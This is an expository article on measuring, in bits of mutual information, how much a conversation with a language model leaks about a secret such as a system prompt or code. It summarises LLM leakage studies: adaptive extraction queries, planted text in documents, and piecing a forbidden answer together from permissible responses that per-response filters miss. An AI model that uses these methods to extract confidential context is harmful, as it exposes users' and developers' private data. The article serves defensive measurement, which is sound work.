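# Mutual information as a measure of how much of a secret a conversation with a model gives away

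## Secrets, transcripts and bits of uncertainty

Mutual information is a quantity from information theory, the mathematical study of communication. It measures how much an observer learns on average about one uncertain thing by finding out another, and is usually expressed in bits. Computer security researchers use it to measure leaks. The mutual information between a secret and everything an outsider can observe is the average amount by which those observations reduce the outsider's uncertainty about the secret. Since about 2024, several groups have applied the idea to language models, which often hold material that their users should not see.

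### A model with something to hide

The secret is usually in the model's context, the text a model works from when it answers. A developer's system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages, is often confidential. Personal assistants carry much more, and *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) lists calendars, credentials, health records and financial data. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) studies company software that may fetch internal documents and emails and place them next to an employee's question. A secret can also be in the training data. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) took articles that a model had seen in training, applied a method meant to make the model forget them, and then treated each article's text as the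 secret an adversary tries to recover.

The adversary sends queries and reads responses but cannot see the model's internals. In the experiments of Fairoze and colleagues, the adversary sees only the text that any customer of the service would see. Some services show more, such as the probability the model gave to each piece of text, or the reasoning it wrote before its answer. The transcript, X, is the full ordered record of queries and responses, together with anything else the adversary sees. It grows with each turn, and the adversary may choose each query based on earlier responses.

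The adversary's prior knowledge matters as much as what the adversary sees in the conversation. The usual assumption is that the adversary knows which model is answering and what kind of value the secret is (a four-digit number, say), and can practise on the same public model beforehand, but doesn't know the value itself. That value, S, stays fixed during the conversation, and treating it as a random variable describes the adversary's uncertainty about it. The responses are themselves random, because a language model samples its text and can answer the same question differently each time.

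### The prior and its entropy

Suppose the model's context contains a four-digit code chosen at random, so that all 10,000 values are equally likely. Fairoze and colleagues ran similar experiments, putting uniformly random numbers of one, two, four and eight digits into the contexts of eight commercial models.

The prior is the probability the adversary gives each possible secret before the first query. Here P(s) = 1/10,000 for every code s. The standard framework, set out in Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), treats the prior as public knowledge, so a defender can't count the adversary's ignorance of how people tend to choose codes as protection.

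Entropy turns a set of probabilities into a single number, the average uncertainty:

H(S) = Σ P(s) × log₂(1/P(s)), summed over all possible secrets s.

When N values are equally likely, this comes to log₂ N. For the code it is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.29 bits. One bit is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss, so guessing the code is a little harder than predicting 13 tosses (8,192 outcomes) and easier than predicting 14 (16,384). Each decimal digit contributes about 3.32 bits.

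Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, derived the logarithm from three conditions that a reasonable measure of uncertainty should meet. It should change smoothly with the probabilities. It should rise with the number of options when all are equally likely. And if someone makes a choice in two steps, the total uncertainty should equal that of the first step plus the average uncertainty of the second. Only the formula above meets all three conditions, apart from the choice of unit. The code illustrates the third condition. Picking which half of the range it lies in takes 1 bit and picking a value within that half takes 12.29, for a total of 13.29. Shannon put little weight on the theorem and thought the definition would have to be justified by its consequences.

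Entropy is highest when all values are equally likely. If half of all users chose the same code and the other half were spread evenly over the remaining 9,999, the entropy would drop to 7.64 bits, even though the number of possible codes would be the same. A leakage figure therefore means little without knowing the prior used to calculate it.

### One answer, one update

Now the adversary asks whether the first digit is 5 or more, and the model truthfully answers yes. Bayes' rule gives the new probabilities, which together form the posterior:

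P(s | x) = P(s) × P(x | s) / Σ P(s′) × P(x | s′), where the sum runs over all possible secrets s′.

The term P(x | s) is the probability that the model gives response x when the secret is s. For a truthful model, the probability of "yes" is 1 for the 5,000 codes that begin with 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, and 0 for the rest. The sum in the denominator is then 5,000 × 0.0001 = 0.5. The probability of each of those 5,000 codes rises from 0.0001 to 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000, and the probability of every other code falls to zero. The entropy of this posterior is log₂ 5,000 = 12.29 bits, exactly one bit less than before the answer. A "no" would also have removed one bit.

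Models are not always truthful or consistent, and the same rule covers that case. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer one time in a hundred, at random. After a "yes", each code in the upper half has a probability of 0.000198, and each code in the lower half has a probability of 0.000002. The adversary can no longer rule out any code, the posterior entropy is 12.37 bits, and the answer gave away 0.92 bits. Shannon worked through the same error rate for a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second. The line transmits 919 bits of information a second, rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which ten or so symbols are wrong.

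### Conditional entropy and mutual information

In both cases above, "yes" and "no" happened to be equally informative. Usually some responses give away more than others, so a general measure has to average over them. The conditional entropy, or remaining uncertainty, is the entropy of the posterior averaged over all the transcripts that could occur, each weighted by its probability:

H(S|X) = Σ P(x) × H(S | X = x), summed over all possible transcripts x.

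Suppose someone asks whether the first digit is a 9. The answer is yes with probability 1/10, which leaves 1,000 codes and 9.97 bits of uncertainty. It is no with probability 9/10, which leaves 9,000 codes and 13.14 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.1 × 9.97 + 0.9 × 13.14, or 12.82 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the uncertainty before and the average uncertainty after:

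I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X).

The question about the 9 leaks 13.29 − 12.82 = 0.47 bits, less than half of what the evenly split question leaks. When X is the record of an entire conversation, the same subtraction gives the total leakage. Smith's slogan for this is that initial uncertainty equals information leaked plus remaining uncertainty. In one of his examples, a program takes a random 32-bit number and outputs its last five bits, so 5 of the initial 32 bits of uncertainty leak and 27 remain.

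The table applies the formula to other truthful responses about the four-digit code.

| What the adversary learns | Remaining uncertainty, on average (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to an unrelated question, worded the same whatever the code | 13.29 | 0 |
| Whether the code is 4071 | 13.29 | 0.0015 |
| Whether the first digit is 5 or more | 12.29 | 1 |
| What the first digit is | 9.97 | 3.32 |
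| The whole code | 0 | 13.29 |

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only when the transcript and the secret are statistically independent. But it is an average, and a single response can leave the adversary less certain than before. In the earlier example, where half the users share a favourite code, the adversary could ask whether a user's code is that favourite. A "yes" reveals the code, while a "no" leaves 9,999 equally likely codes and raises the entropy from 7.64 bits to 13.29. The remaining uncertainty averages 6.64 bits over the two answers, so the question still leaks one bit.

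Mutual information is also symmetric, so I(S;X) equals H(X) − H(X|S), the variability of the responses minus the variability that remains when the secret is fixed. This form is useful for language models. A model that writes a different story at every request produces highly unpredictable text, but nearly all of that unpredictability may have nothing to do with the secret. Smith notes that, for programs in general, the entropy of the output is a fair measure of the leak if the program is deterministic but overstates it if the program makes random choices.

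The formulas also assume that the adversary knows every P(x | s) and calculates the posterior without error. Smith calls this a worst-case viewpoint, since working back from an output to the possible secrets may take far too much work in practice. Someone with a poor understanding of how the model behaves will learn less from the same transcript.

### Why count bits at all

A conversation can reveal part of a secret without ever stating it. Suppose the secret is a four-digit code, and the model reveals in one answer that the code is even and in another that it begins with 5 or more. Searching the responses for the code, the obvious test for a leak, would find nothing, yet the two answers together reduce the possible codes from 10,000 to 2,500. The total is easy to track in bits because the two facts are independent and each removes one bit, so the uncertainty falls from 13.29 bits to 12.29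 and then to 11.29.

In *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) criticize most safety tests for checking only whether each response is permissible on its own. An adversary can piece together a forbidden answer from permissible responses, so they compare the probability the adversary assigns to the correct answer before and after a whole series of exchanges. They point to a similar, older failure in data privacy. Data holders once thought that deleting names made a dataset anonymous, but combinations of harmless attributes, joined with outside information, could identify a person.

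A model can leak a secret without hinting at it in words. In Holtzman and West's *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models kept a secret word out of every story they wrote, yet a second model could match word to story up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. All eight models that Fairoze and colleagues tested refused every one of 160 direct requests, but a decoder (a program that turns a transcript into probabilities for the possible secrets) recovered 82% of one model's secret four-digit numbers from its answers to ordinary requests.

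Some systems can't work without leaking information, which is also a reason to prefer a graded measure to a ban on all leaks. A password checker has to reject wrong passwords, and each rejection rules out one possible value. With the four-digit code, checking a single guess leaks 0.0015 bits on average. That is too little to call the checker broken, but it would fail a zero-leakage rule. Smith gives elections as another case, where the votes are secret but the tally has to be public. In such cases, a defender needs to know how much leaks and how fast it adds up.

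### Where the measure comes from

In 1948 Shannon was concerned with noise on telegraph and telephone lines, not with adversaries. He called the receiver's remaining uncertainty about the message "equivocation" and defined the rate of transmission as the entropy of the source minus the equivocation, which is the subtraction used above. An engineer wants this difference to be as large as possible, whereas someone guarding a secret wants it to be small. Shannon credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey, and the term "mutual information" came later, from Robert Fano.

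Mutual information came into security through the study of programs, where the classic requirement was noninterference, meaning that a program's public outputs must not depend at all on its secret inputs. Useful programs often break that rule, so researchers looked for a way to measure how far they break it. Smith traces the idea to early work by Denning and by Gray, and describes how Clark, Hunt, Malacaria and others settled on entropy as the measure of initial uncertainty and mutual information as the measure of the leak. He accepted this as the emerging consensus but criticized it because a secret can have high entropy and still be easy to guess in one try. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) attributes this problem to averaging, which suits a communication line in constant use better than an adversary who sees only one or a few outputs.

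Repeated questioning entered this field through work on side channels, which are physical traces such as the running time or power consumption of a device that handles a cryptographic key. In *An information-theoretic model for adaptive side-channel attacks*, Köpf and Basin (2007) modelled an adversary who picks each new measurement after seeing the results of the last. In the journal version, Köpf and Basin (2011) express the remaining uncertainty as a function of the number of interactions, which is very nearly what one now wants to know about a chatbot. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011), which also covers interactive systems, likewise defines leakage as initial minus remaining uncertainty.

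Work on language models adopted this framework with few changes. Glukhov and colleagues compare the adversary's belief before and after an exchange, using a variant of mutual information that counts only gains in confidence about forbidden answers. Balashov and colleagues track the remaining uncertainty after each round of a dialogue, and Kaneko and Baldwin count leaked bits per query. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) sets a budget for the mutual information and computes the remaining uncertainty as the expected entropy of the posterior after a session. It states its budgets in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. A nat is about 1.44 bits, so the four-digit code holds 9.21 nats.

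## Total leakage defined over a whole conversation

In turn t of a conversation with T turns, Qₜ is the query, Aₜ is the response, and Xₜ is the record up to the end of that turn. The full transcript X is Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂ and so on through turn T, and the total leakage is still I(S;X) = H(S) − H(S|X). Balashov and colleagues use the same definition for a dialogue with a company's assistant. The total cannot exceed H(S), so a conversation of any length leaks at most 13.29 bits about a random four-digit code.

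When X is a whole conversation, it depends on the adversary's choices as well as on the secret S and the model. Two analysts can therefore correctly calculate different values of the mutual information I(S;X) for the same model if they make different assumptions about the adversary.

### What to settle before calculating

The most basic choice is which variable S to treat as the secret. Suppose a system prompt contains a four-digit code and several paragraphs of instructions, and the model truthfully says that the code's first digit is 5 or more. That response leaks 1 bit about the code, 1 bit about the first digit and nothing about the last digit. If S is the whole system prompt, a response that paraphrases the instructions leaks a lot, even if it reveals nothing about the code.

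Published figures share a unit, but they don't all measure information about the same thing. In Kaneko and Baldwin's theory, the target can be an entire hidden text, but in their experiments they estimate the mutual information between what the adversary sees and a label for whether the attack succeeded. For system prompts, an attack succeeds if it recovers a text that scores at least 0.80 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the original. A yes-or-no label has at most 1 bit of entropy, so these estimates don't measure how many bits of the system prompt leaked.

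The adversary may also want something that is not in the context, such as a diagnosis that can be inferred from a list of prescriptions. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* treats secrets of this kind, which are only correlated with what the system holds. If the responses depend on the diagnosis only through the prescriptions, they can't leak more mutual information about the diagnosis than about the prescriptions. This is a standard result called the data processing inequality. Low leakage about the prescriptions therefore guarantees low leakage about the diagnosis, but responses that leak little about the diagnosis may still leak a lot about the prescriptions.

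The prior has to reflect what the adversary already knows. If that side knowledge is K, the calculation starts from H(S|K) instead of H(S), and the total becomes I(S;X|K). Someone who already knows the first digit of the code starts with 9.97 bits of uncertainty, and a response that reveals it leaks nothing to them, though it would leak 3.32 bits to a stranger. Side knowledge can also make a leak larger. An encrypted copy of the code is useless to most readers but gives all 13.29 bits to a reader who holds the key.

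Mutual information, I(S;X), uses the same distribution for how often each secret occurs and for what the adversary believes, so it measures leakage to an adversary whose beliefs match the true frequencies. An adversary's beliefs may be wrong, for example if it treats all codes as equally likely when half of all users choose the same one. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) handles such cases by separating the adversary's belief from a baseline distribution used to judge the attack's success.

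Total leakage also depends on what the adversary can see. Kaneko and Baldwin compare four settings: the answer text alone, the text with the model's visible reasoning, the text with token probabilities, and all three together. Showing all three cut the number of queries their adaptive attacks needed by roughly a factor of ten. For a given strategy, adding a visible signal never lowers the total leakage, because the adversary can ignore the signal.

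The timing of a reply can also leak information, which is easy to overlook. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) describes a password checker that compares a guess with the password bit by bit and stops at the first mismatch. Every rejection looks the same, but its timing shows how many leading bits were correct. If a program checks a four-digit code digit by digit in the same way, one random guess leaks 0.0015 bits through the text of the reply, but 0.52 bits, about 350 times as much, when timing is included.

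Total leakage also depends on the model's own randomness and on whether the adversary can see it. Alvim and colleagues give the example of a participant who tosses a fair coin, then announces a secret bit unchanged if the coin lands on one side and flipped if it lands on the other. The announcement leaks 0 bits to an outsider who can't see the coin, but the whole bit to one who can. A language model that samples its text makes many hidden random choices like this, so the leakage figure for a model with random sampling may not hold for the same model with sampling switched off, or for a service that lets customers choose the random seed.

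### One strategy or the best one

The remaining choice is the adversary's strategy. In *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni define a strategy as a rule that gives the next query for each possible sequence of earlier observations. Given the response probabilities, the prior and the strategy determine the probability of each combination of secret and transcript. Without a strategy, P(x) and I(S;X) are undefined.

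Depending on which questions the adversary asks, a conversation can leak none of the secret or all of it. Suppose a model truthfully answers 14 yes-or-no questions about the four-digit code. An adversary who halves the list of remaining codes with each question will find the code, so the conversation leaks all 13.29 bits. An adversary who instead tries 14 particular codes, one after another, gains 0.02 bits. If all 14 questions are about the weather, the conversation leaks nothing about the code.

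Boreale and Pampaloni distinguish the leakage of a particular strategy under a particular prior from the maximum leakage over all strategies under that prior. The maximum bears on whether an adversary could eventually recover nearly the whole secret. (They also define a maximum over both priors and strategies.) A test of a real model measures only the strategy the testers ran, so its result is at best a lower bound on the maximum over strategies, and a low score may simply mean that the testers asked poor questions.

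Letting the adversary choose queries at random doesn't raise the maximum leakage. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* explains this by imagining that the adversary makes all its random choices before the conversation starts. The random strategy then amounts to drawing one deterministic strategy from a collection and following it. Its leakage is the average over the collection, so at least one of the deterministic strategies leaks at least as much.

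### Adding up the turns

To see where in a conversation the leak happens, follow the remaining uncertainty from turn to turn. It starts at H(S), falls on average to H(S|X₁) after one turn and to H(S|X₂) after two, and ends at H(S|X). The total drop is the sum of the drops in the individual turns:

I(S;X) = [H(S) − H(S|X₁)] + [H(S|X₁) − H(S|X₂)] + … , up to turn T.

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all of them cancel except H(S) and H(S|X). Each turn adds two items to the record, a query and then a response. The drop in turn t therefore splits in two:

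H(S|Xₜ₋₁) − H(S|Xₜ) = I(S; Qₜ | Xₜ₋₁) + I(S; Aₜ | Qₜ, Xₜ₋₁).

The vertical bar means "given what is already on record", so I(S; Aₜ | Qₜ, Xₜ₋₁) is the uncertainty about the secret just before the response minus the uncertainty just after it, averaged over all possible conversations up to that point.

The query term is zero. The adversary chooses Qₜ by looking at the earlier transcript and perhaps tossing some coins. The transcript is already on record, and the coins have nothing to do with the secret, so an onlooker who has read everything so far learns nothing about S from seeing the next query. This holds even if the adversary uses the same private coin tosses throughout. The model's responses depend on those tosses only through the queries, which are in the record, so the tosses and the secret remain independent for anyone who has read it. Only the response terms are left:

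I(S;X) = Σ I(S; Aₜ | Qₜ, Xₜ₋₁), summed over turns 1 to T.

This is the chain rule for a conversation, and each term in the sum is the leakage per answer for that turn. The rule is exact, and it allows adaptive queries and responses that depend on the whole conversation so far. Boreale and Pampaloni work with a simpler system in which each answer depends only on the secret and the current query, so their setup suits a database better than a chatbot.

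A two-turn conversation about the four-digit code shows how the averaging works. The adversary starts by asking whether the first digit is a 9, and the response leaks 0.47 bits. If the answer is yes (probability 0.1), the adversary asks for the second digit, and the response leaks 3.32 bits. If the answer is no, the adversary asks whether the first digit is 5 or more. Four of the nine remaining digits are, so that response leaks 0.99 bits. The second turn therefore leaks 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 1.22 bits on average, and the total is 1.69 bits.

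The query term is zero only if the person writing the queries doesn't know the secret. Balashov and colleagues also study attacks in which an outsider plants text in a document that an employee then asks the assistant to work on. The employee may know the secret and word the request differently because of it. If the outsider can see that request, it can leak information about the secret, so I(S; Qₜ | Xₜ₋₁) has to stay in the sum.

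### Why the queries belong in the record

Queries add nothing of their own, but they should be kept along with the responses because a response often can't be understood without its query.

Let the secret S be two random bits, so H(S) = 2. The adversary tosses a coin to decide which bit to ask for, and the model truthfully gives its value. Suppose the record contains a request for the left bit and the response 1. Only the left bit is now known, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the response has leaked 1 bit.

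If we remove the query and keep only the response, "1", we can't tell which bit it refers to. By Bayes' rule, the secret 11 has probability 1/2, because it produces a "1" whichever bit the adversary asked for. The secrets 10 and 01 have probability 1/4 each, and 00 is impossible. The entropy of this posterior is 1.5 bits, and a response of "0" gives the same figure by symmetry. So I(S;A) is 0.5 bits, half the true leak. This is how much a bystander would learn from seeing only the model's side of the conversation, but the adversary also knows which question was asked.

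Balashov and colleagues mistakenly drop the queries between one formula and the next. They include the queries in the transcript and in their definition of total leakage, but they define the gain in turn t as I(S; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁), where O is the model's output. Summed over all turns, this gives I(S; O₁, …, O_T). In the two-bit example that sum is 0.5, while their own definition gives 1. They do condition on the query when they describe how an adversary would pick the most informative one. The formulas are the useful part of the paper here, because its curve of leakage against the number of queries is an illustration and its attacks took place in a simulated company system. Kaneko and Baldwin also omit the queries from the chain rule in their proof.

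If the strategy is deterministic, leaving out the queries doesn't change the total, because anyone who knows the strategy can work out Q₁ before the conversation starts, Q₂ from the first response, and so on. Boreale and Pampaloni can leave queries out of the observations because they consider only deterministic strategies. They also show how to include queries, by treating each one as part of the observation that follows it. If the queries are random, a sum that leaves them out may understate the total but never overstate it. This matters most to a defender who wants an upper limit, since a limit on that sum doesn't limit what the adversary learns.

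### Why nobody can score the answers one at a time

Each term of the chain rule accounts for everything earlier in the conversation. Scoring each response separately and adding the scores can overestimate or underestimate the total leakage, though it would be simpler.

Suppose the secret S is a single random bit. In one turn the model reports the result of a fair coin toss, R, as 0 or 1. In a later turn it reports S XOR R, which is 0 if the two bits are the same and 1 if they differ. The coin toss is independent of the secret, so it leaks 0 bits. The later response, taken alone, is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it also leaks 0 bits. Together the two responses reveal S completely, so the total leakage is 1 bit even though the separate scores add up to 0. The chain rule gives the correct total because it assigns 0 bits to the coin toss and 1 bit to the later response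 given the coin toss. A filter that scored each response separately and allowed those with a score of 0 would allow both.

Repetition causes the opposite error, making the sum of the separate measurements too high. If the model truthfully says twice that the first digit is 5 or more, each response leaks 1 bit when measured separately, but the two together also leak only 1 bit.

Most real cases are less simple. If the model that gives a wrong answer one time in a hundred answers the same yes-or-no question twice, with independent errors, each answer leaks 0.92 bits on its own. Together they leak 0.98 bits, less than their sum of 1.84, because the second answer only checks the first and adds 0.06 bits. If the model always repeated its first answer, the second would add nothing.

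This last example conflicts with an equation in Kaneko and Baldwin. They assume that the signals from different queries are independent of one another once the secret is known and all follow the same distribution, and conclude that N queries leak exactly N times as much as one. The two noisy answers meet both conditions but leak 0.98 bits, not the 1.84 bits the equation gives. The assumptions do imply that the total is at most the sum of the separate scores. Their minimum number of queries still holds, since the argument for it needs only this upper bound.

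That bound doesn't hold for the coin-toss example, because its responses are not independent given the secret. Someone who knows S can work out S XOR R from R. Chatbots are closer to this case than to Kaneko and Baldwin's assumption, since a model reads its own earlier responses before writing the next one. A tester who adds up the scores for a chatbot's separate responses therefore can't be sure whether the sum is too high or too low.

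### Secrets that arise during the conversation

So far, S has been fixed before the first turn, but some secrets arise later. A model might make up a password halfway through a conversation, or a user might make a private choice after reading an assistant's recommendation. I(S;X) is still defined for such secrets, but it is less clear that it should be called "leakage".

Alvim, Andrés and Palamidessi, in *Information Flow in Interactive Systems*, illustrate the problem with a shopping website. A seller offers either a cheap or an expensive product, and then one of two buyers, one rich and one poor, takes it. Everyone can see the offer, but the buyer's identity is secret. In one version, the two offers are equally likely, and the poor buyer takes the product 2/3 of the time when it is cheap and 1/3 of the time when it is expensive. The probability that the offer was cheap, given that the buyer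 was poor, is then 2/3. If the poor buyer instead takes the expensive product only 1/6 of the time, that probability rises to 4/5, even though the seller's two offers are still equally likely.

In the usual framework, P(x|s) describes the system and stays the same whatever the prior. On this website it changes with the buyers' habits, so it doesn't describe the site and an analyst can't use it to calculate the site's capacity. The mutual information between buyer and offer also changes, from 0.08 to 0.20 bits. Both values are positive even though the offer came first and the site had no information about the buyer to give away.

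The authors attribute this to symmetry. Mutual information measures correlation regardless of direction, so it rises just as much when what people see influences the secret as when the secret influences what people see. In their extreme example, a system shows a random bit unrelated to its secret input, and the environment then sets the next secret to match that bit. The mutual information between secrets and observations is above zero from the second step on, although the system's output never depends on a secret.

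Whether this counts as a leak depends on a principle that Alvim and colleagues state openly. In the ordinary framework, the prior is something the adversary knows from outside, and nobody blames the system for it. They extend this to secrets that arise later: if the adversary knows how people react to what they see, that knowledge is part of the prior too. On this view only the flow from secrets to observations is leakage. To measure it they use directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. Write Sₜ for the secret that arises in step t and Oₜ for the observation that follows it. The directed information from secrets to observations is

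Σ I(S₁, …, Sₜ; Oₜ | O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁), summed over steps 1 to T.

The chain rule for mutual information has the same form as directed information, except that every term contains all the secrets, including those that don't exist yet. Directed information counts only the secrets up to step t, since an observation can't carry information from a later secret. The flow in the other direction is the sum of I(Sₜ; O₁, …, Oₜ₋₁ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁), which measures how much each new secret depends on earlier observations. The two flows add up to the mutual information. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) describes directed information as mutual information minus the dependence of the next input on previous output.

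The difference can be large enough to reverse a comparison. *Formal approaches to information hiding* analyzes an anonymous auction with two bidders and two rounds, where the bidders' identities are secret and the seller's price increases are public. The table gives the results in bits for three versions.

| Version of the auction | Mutual information | From bidders to prices (directed information) | From prices to bidders |
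|---|---|---|---|
| Seller doesn't know who bid; prices influence who bids next | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Seller knows who bid and favours one bidder; prices influence who bids next | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Prices depend on who bid; bidders ignore them | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The auction with the uninformed seller appears to leak the most of the three when leakage is measured by mutual information, but it leaks the least when measured by directed information. This small leak comes mainly from the need to signal that the auction has ended.

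The case for directed information depends on accepting the principle, and Alvim and colleagues acknowledge that one might not. An onlooker at the first auction can still make a good guess at who is bidding. If the question is how much the onlooker can work out, mutual information is the right total. They also consider an adversary who deliberately uses the observations to influence the secrets. Part of the leak then comes from the system and part from the adversary's interference, and mutual information again gives the sum. This second case is more worrying for language models. If an adversary can plant text that steers a model towards a predictable password, the user is just as exposed even though the information flowed from the text to the password.

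Fixing the secret S before the first turn avoids the dispute. Nothing in the conversation can then change S, so the flow from observations to secrets is zero and directed information equals mutual information. *Formal approaches to information hiding* proves this equality for any system without such feedback, and its argument for mutual information as a measure of leakage depends on it. The equality holds even when the adversary adapts its queries to earlier responses, because those responses affect only the queries and not the secret. Experiments can easily fix the secret in advance, as Fairoze and colleagues did by placing random numbers in the context before the conversation.

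When a secret arises during the conversation, redefining the secret variable can restore the condition. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* treats each party's input as a complete strategy, a rule for what the party will do after anything it might see. The two parties choose their strategies independently, before the interaction begins. The secret is then the rule by which a user or a model will pick later values, and that rule exists from the start. This changes what leakage measures, from bits about the password someone ended up with to bits about how they would choose in every possible situation.

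## Remaining uncertainty and the chance of guessing the secret

An adversary who wants to open an account has to guess the code. Knowing the remaining uncertainty H(S|X) only limits the chance of a correct guess to a range, given by two inequalities. The range is narrow when little uncertainty remains, but otherwise it is wide.

### Averages and single transcripts

As with the favourite code that half of all users shared, a single answer can raise the adversary's uncertainty even when the question lowers it on average. Suppose a four-digit code is the factory default with probability 0.9 and otherwise equally likely to be each of the other 9,999 values. Asking whether it is the default leaks 0.47 bits, because the uncertainty falls from 1.80 bits to an average of 1.33 bits. If the answer is "no", however, the uncertainty rises to 13.29 bits.

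The chance of a correct guess barely changes. Before asking, the adversary would guess the default and be right 90% of the time. Afterwards, the adversary is certain in nine cases out of ten and has a 1 in 9,999 chance in the tenth, which averages 90.001%. The answer removes about a quarter of the uncertainty, but the adversary mainly learns whether the guess is right, which is valuable mainly if a wrong guess locks the account.

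Seeing the transcript can never raise the average uncertainty about the secret, whether uncertainty is measured by entropy or by many other measures. Boreale and Pampaloni allow any continuous measure that is concave, meaning that a mixture of two distributions is at least as uncertain as the two are on average. The prior is a mixture of the posteriors, each weighted by how often its transcript occurs, so the posteriors can't be more uncertain on average than the prior.

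Reporting the worst transcript instead of the average can overstate the leak. Smith discusses one such measure, from Köpf and Basin, which is the expected number of guesses needed to find the secret after the most revealing output. A password checker's "correct" output identifies the password completely, so the measure gives the checker the same score as a program that publishes the password, even though a random guess at a four-digit code has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing that output.

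When the average remaining entropy is small, few conversations can leave much uncertainty about the secret. Entropy can't be negative, so if 0.1 bits remain on average, at most one conversation in ten can leave 1 bit or more. A large average can still include some conversations that give the whole secret away.

### Little uncertainty means a good guess

The adversary's best guess after reading a transcript x is the secret with the highest posterior probability, p_max(x). We can derive a lower bound on this probability with a short argument.

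The entropy of the posterior is the average of log₂(1/P(s|x)) over the possible secrets. No secret has a probability above p_max(x), so every term in the average is at least log₂(1/p_max(x)), and so is the average itself. Rearranging gives

p_max(x) ≥ 2^(−H(S|X = x)).

This holds for each transcript, and the remaining step is to average over transcripts. The curve 2^(−h) is convex, so its average value is at least its value at the average h. (This is Jensen's inequality.) Hence

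chance that the best guess is right ≥ 2^(−H(S|X)).

With 0.1 bits of uncertainty left, the adversary guesses the secret at least 2^(−0.1) = 93% of the time, and with 1 bit left, at least half the time. The bound is exact when every transcript leaves the same number of equally likely secrets. For example, if the model reveals the first digit of a random four-digit code, 1,000 codes remain possible, which is 9.97 bits of uncertainty, and the adversary has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing the right one.

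Santhi and Vardy, in *On an Improvement over Rényi's Equivocation Bound* (2006), derive the same bound from the sum of the squared posterior probabilities. That sum is the success rate of an adversary who draws a guess at random from the posterior. This adversary succeeds with probability at least 2^(−H(S|X)), and one who guesses the most likely secret does at least as well.

Their bound replaced older ones that are uninformative when much uncertainty remains. Alfréd Rényi had shown that the probability of a wrong guess is at most H(S|X), and Hellman and Raviv had lowered the bound to half of H(S|X). Since no probability exceeds 1, Rényi's bound is uninformative when H(S|X) is 1 bit or more, and Hellman and Raviv's when it is 2 bits or more. Below 1 bit, however, Hellman and Raviv's bound is the tightest of the three. With 0.1 bits left, it limits the probability of error to 5%, so the adversary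 guesses correctly at least 95% of the time.

### A good guess means little uncertainty

Fano's inequality works in the opposite direction, from the success rate to the remaining uncertainty. If there are N possible secrets and the adversary's guess is wrong with probability e, then

H(S|X) ≤ h(e) + e × log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) = e × log₂(1/e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1/(1 − e)) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e.

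To see why, imagine a referee who tells the adversary whether the guess is right. The uncertainty about the secret is at most the uncertainty about the verdict plus the uncertainty that remains once the adversary hears it. The verdict accounts for at most h(e) bits. If the guess is right, no uncertainty remains. If it is wrong, which happens with probability e, at most N − 1 secrets are still possible, so at most log₂(N − 1) bits remain.

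An adversary who names the four-digit code correctly 99% of the time can therefore have at most 0.081 + 0.133 = 0.21 bits of uncertainty left on average. The limit is looser for larger secrets, because a wrong guess leaves more possible values. For a 128-bit key, the same success rate allows up to 1.36 bits.

The inequality holds for any method of guessing, so a measured success rate can be used to calculate a minimum leakage, and can also give a minimum number of queries. Fairoze and colleagues reached an 82% success rate on four-digit numbers with Claude Opus 4.6. If that rate held in general, at most 3.07 of the 13.29 bits would remain unknown, so the model's answers would have leaked at least 10.2 bits on average. But 82% was the best result over many combinations of prompts and decoders, and a fresh test might well give a lower rate and a smaller minimum.

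Success rates and uncertainty in bits can seem inconsistent, as in their results for two-digit numbers. The best decoders recovered every test number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet the lowest uncertainty they calculated from the decoders' probabilities was 2.06 bits for Opus and 0.54 bits for Gemini, out of 6.64. By Fano's inequality, even a 3% error rate would leave at most 0.39 bits of uncertainty.

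Underconfidence could explain the gap. A decoder that gave the right digit a probability of 49% every time, and spread the rest over the other nine digits, would name every number correctly and still score 2.06 bits of uncertainty. The success rate and the uncertainty are also each the best result on their own measure, so they may come from different decoders.

### How much room the bounds leave

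The table gives the lowest and highest chance of guessing a random four-digit code in one try, for several values of the remaining uncertainty.

| Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Lowest possible chance | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 94.7% |
| 3.32 | 10% | 80.4% |
| 6.64 | 1% | 57.4% |
| 9.97 | 0.1% | 31.8% |
| 12.29 | 0.02% | 11.4% |

Both columns describe models that could exist. When 1 bit or more of uncertainty remains, the chance is lowest for a model that always narrows the code down to the same number of equally likely values. At 0.1 bits, it is lowest for a model that reveals the code in nine conversations out of ten and leaves two candidates in the tenth. The chance is highest for a model that names a single code, which is correct with the stated probability and is otherwise a wrong code chosen at random. *Sharp Bounds on Arimoto's Conditional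 Rényi Entropies Between Two Distinct Orders* (2017) derives limits of this kind for a family of entropies that includes Shannon's.

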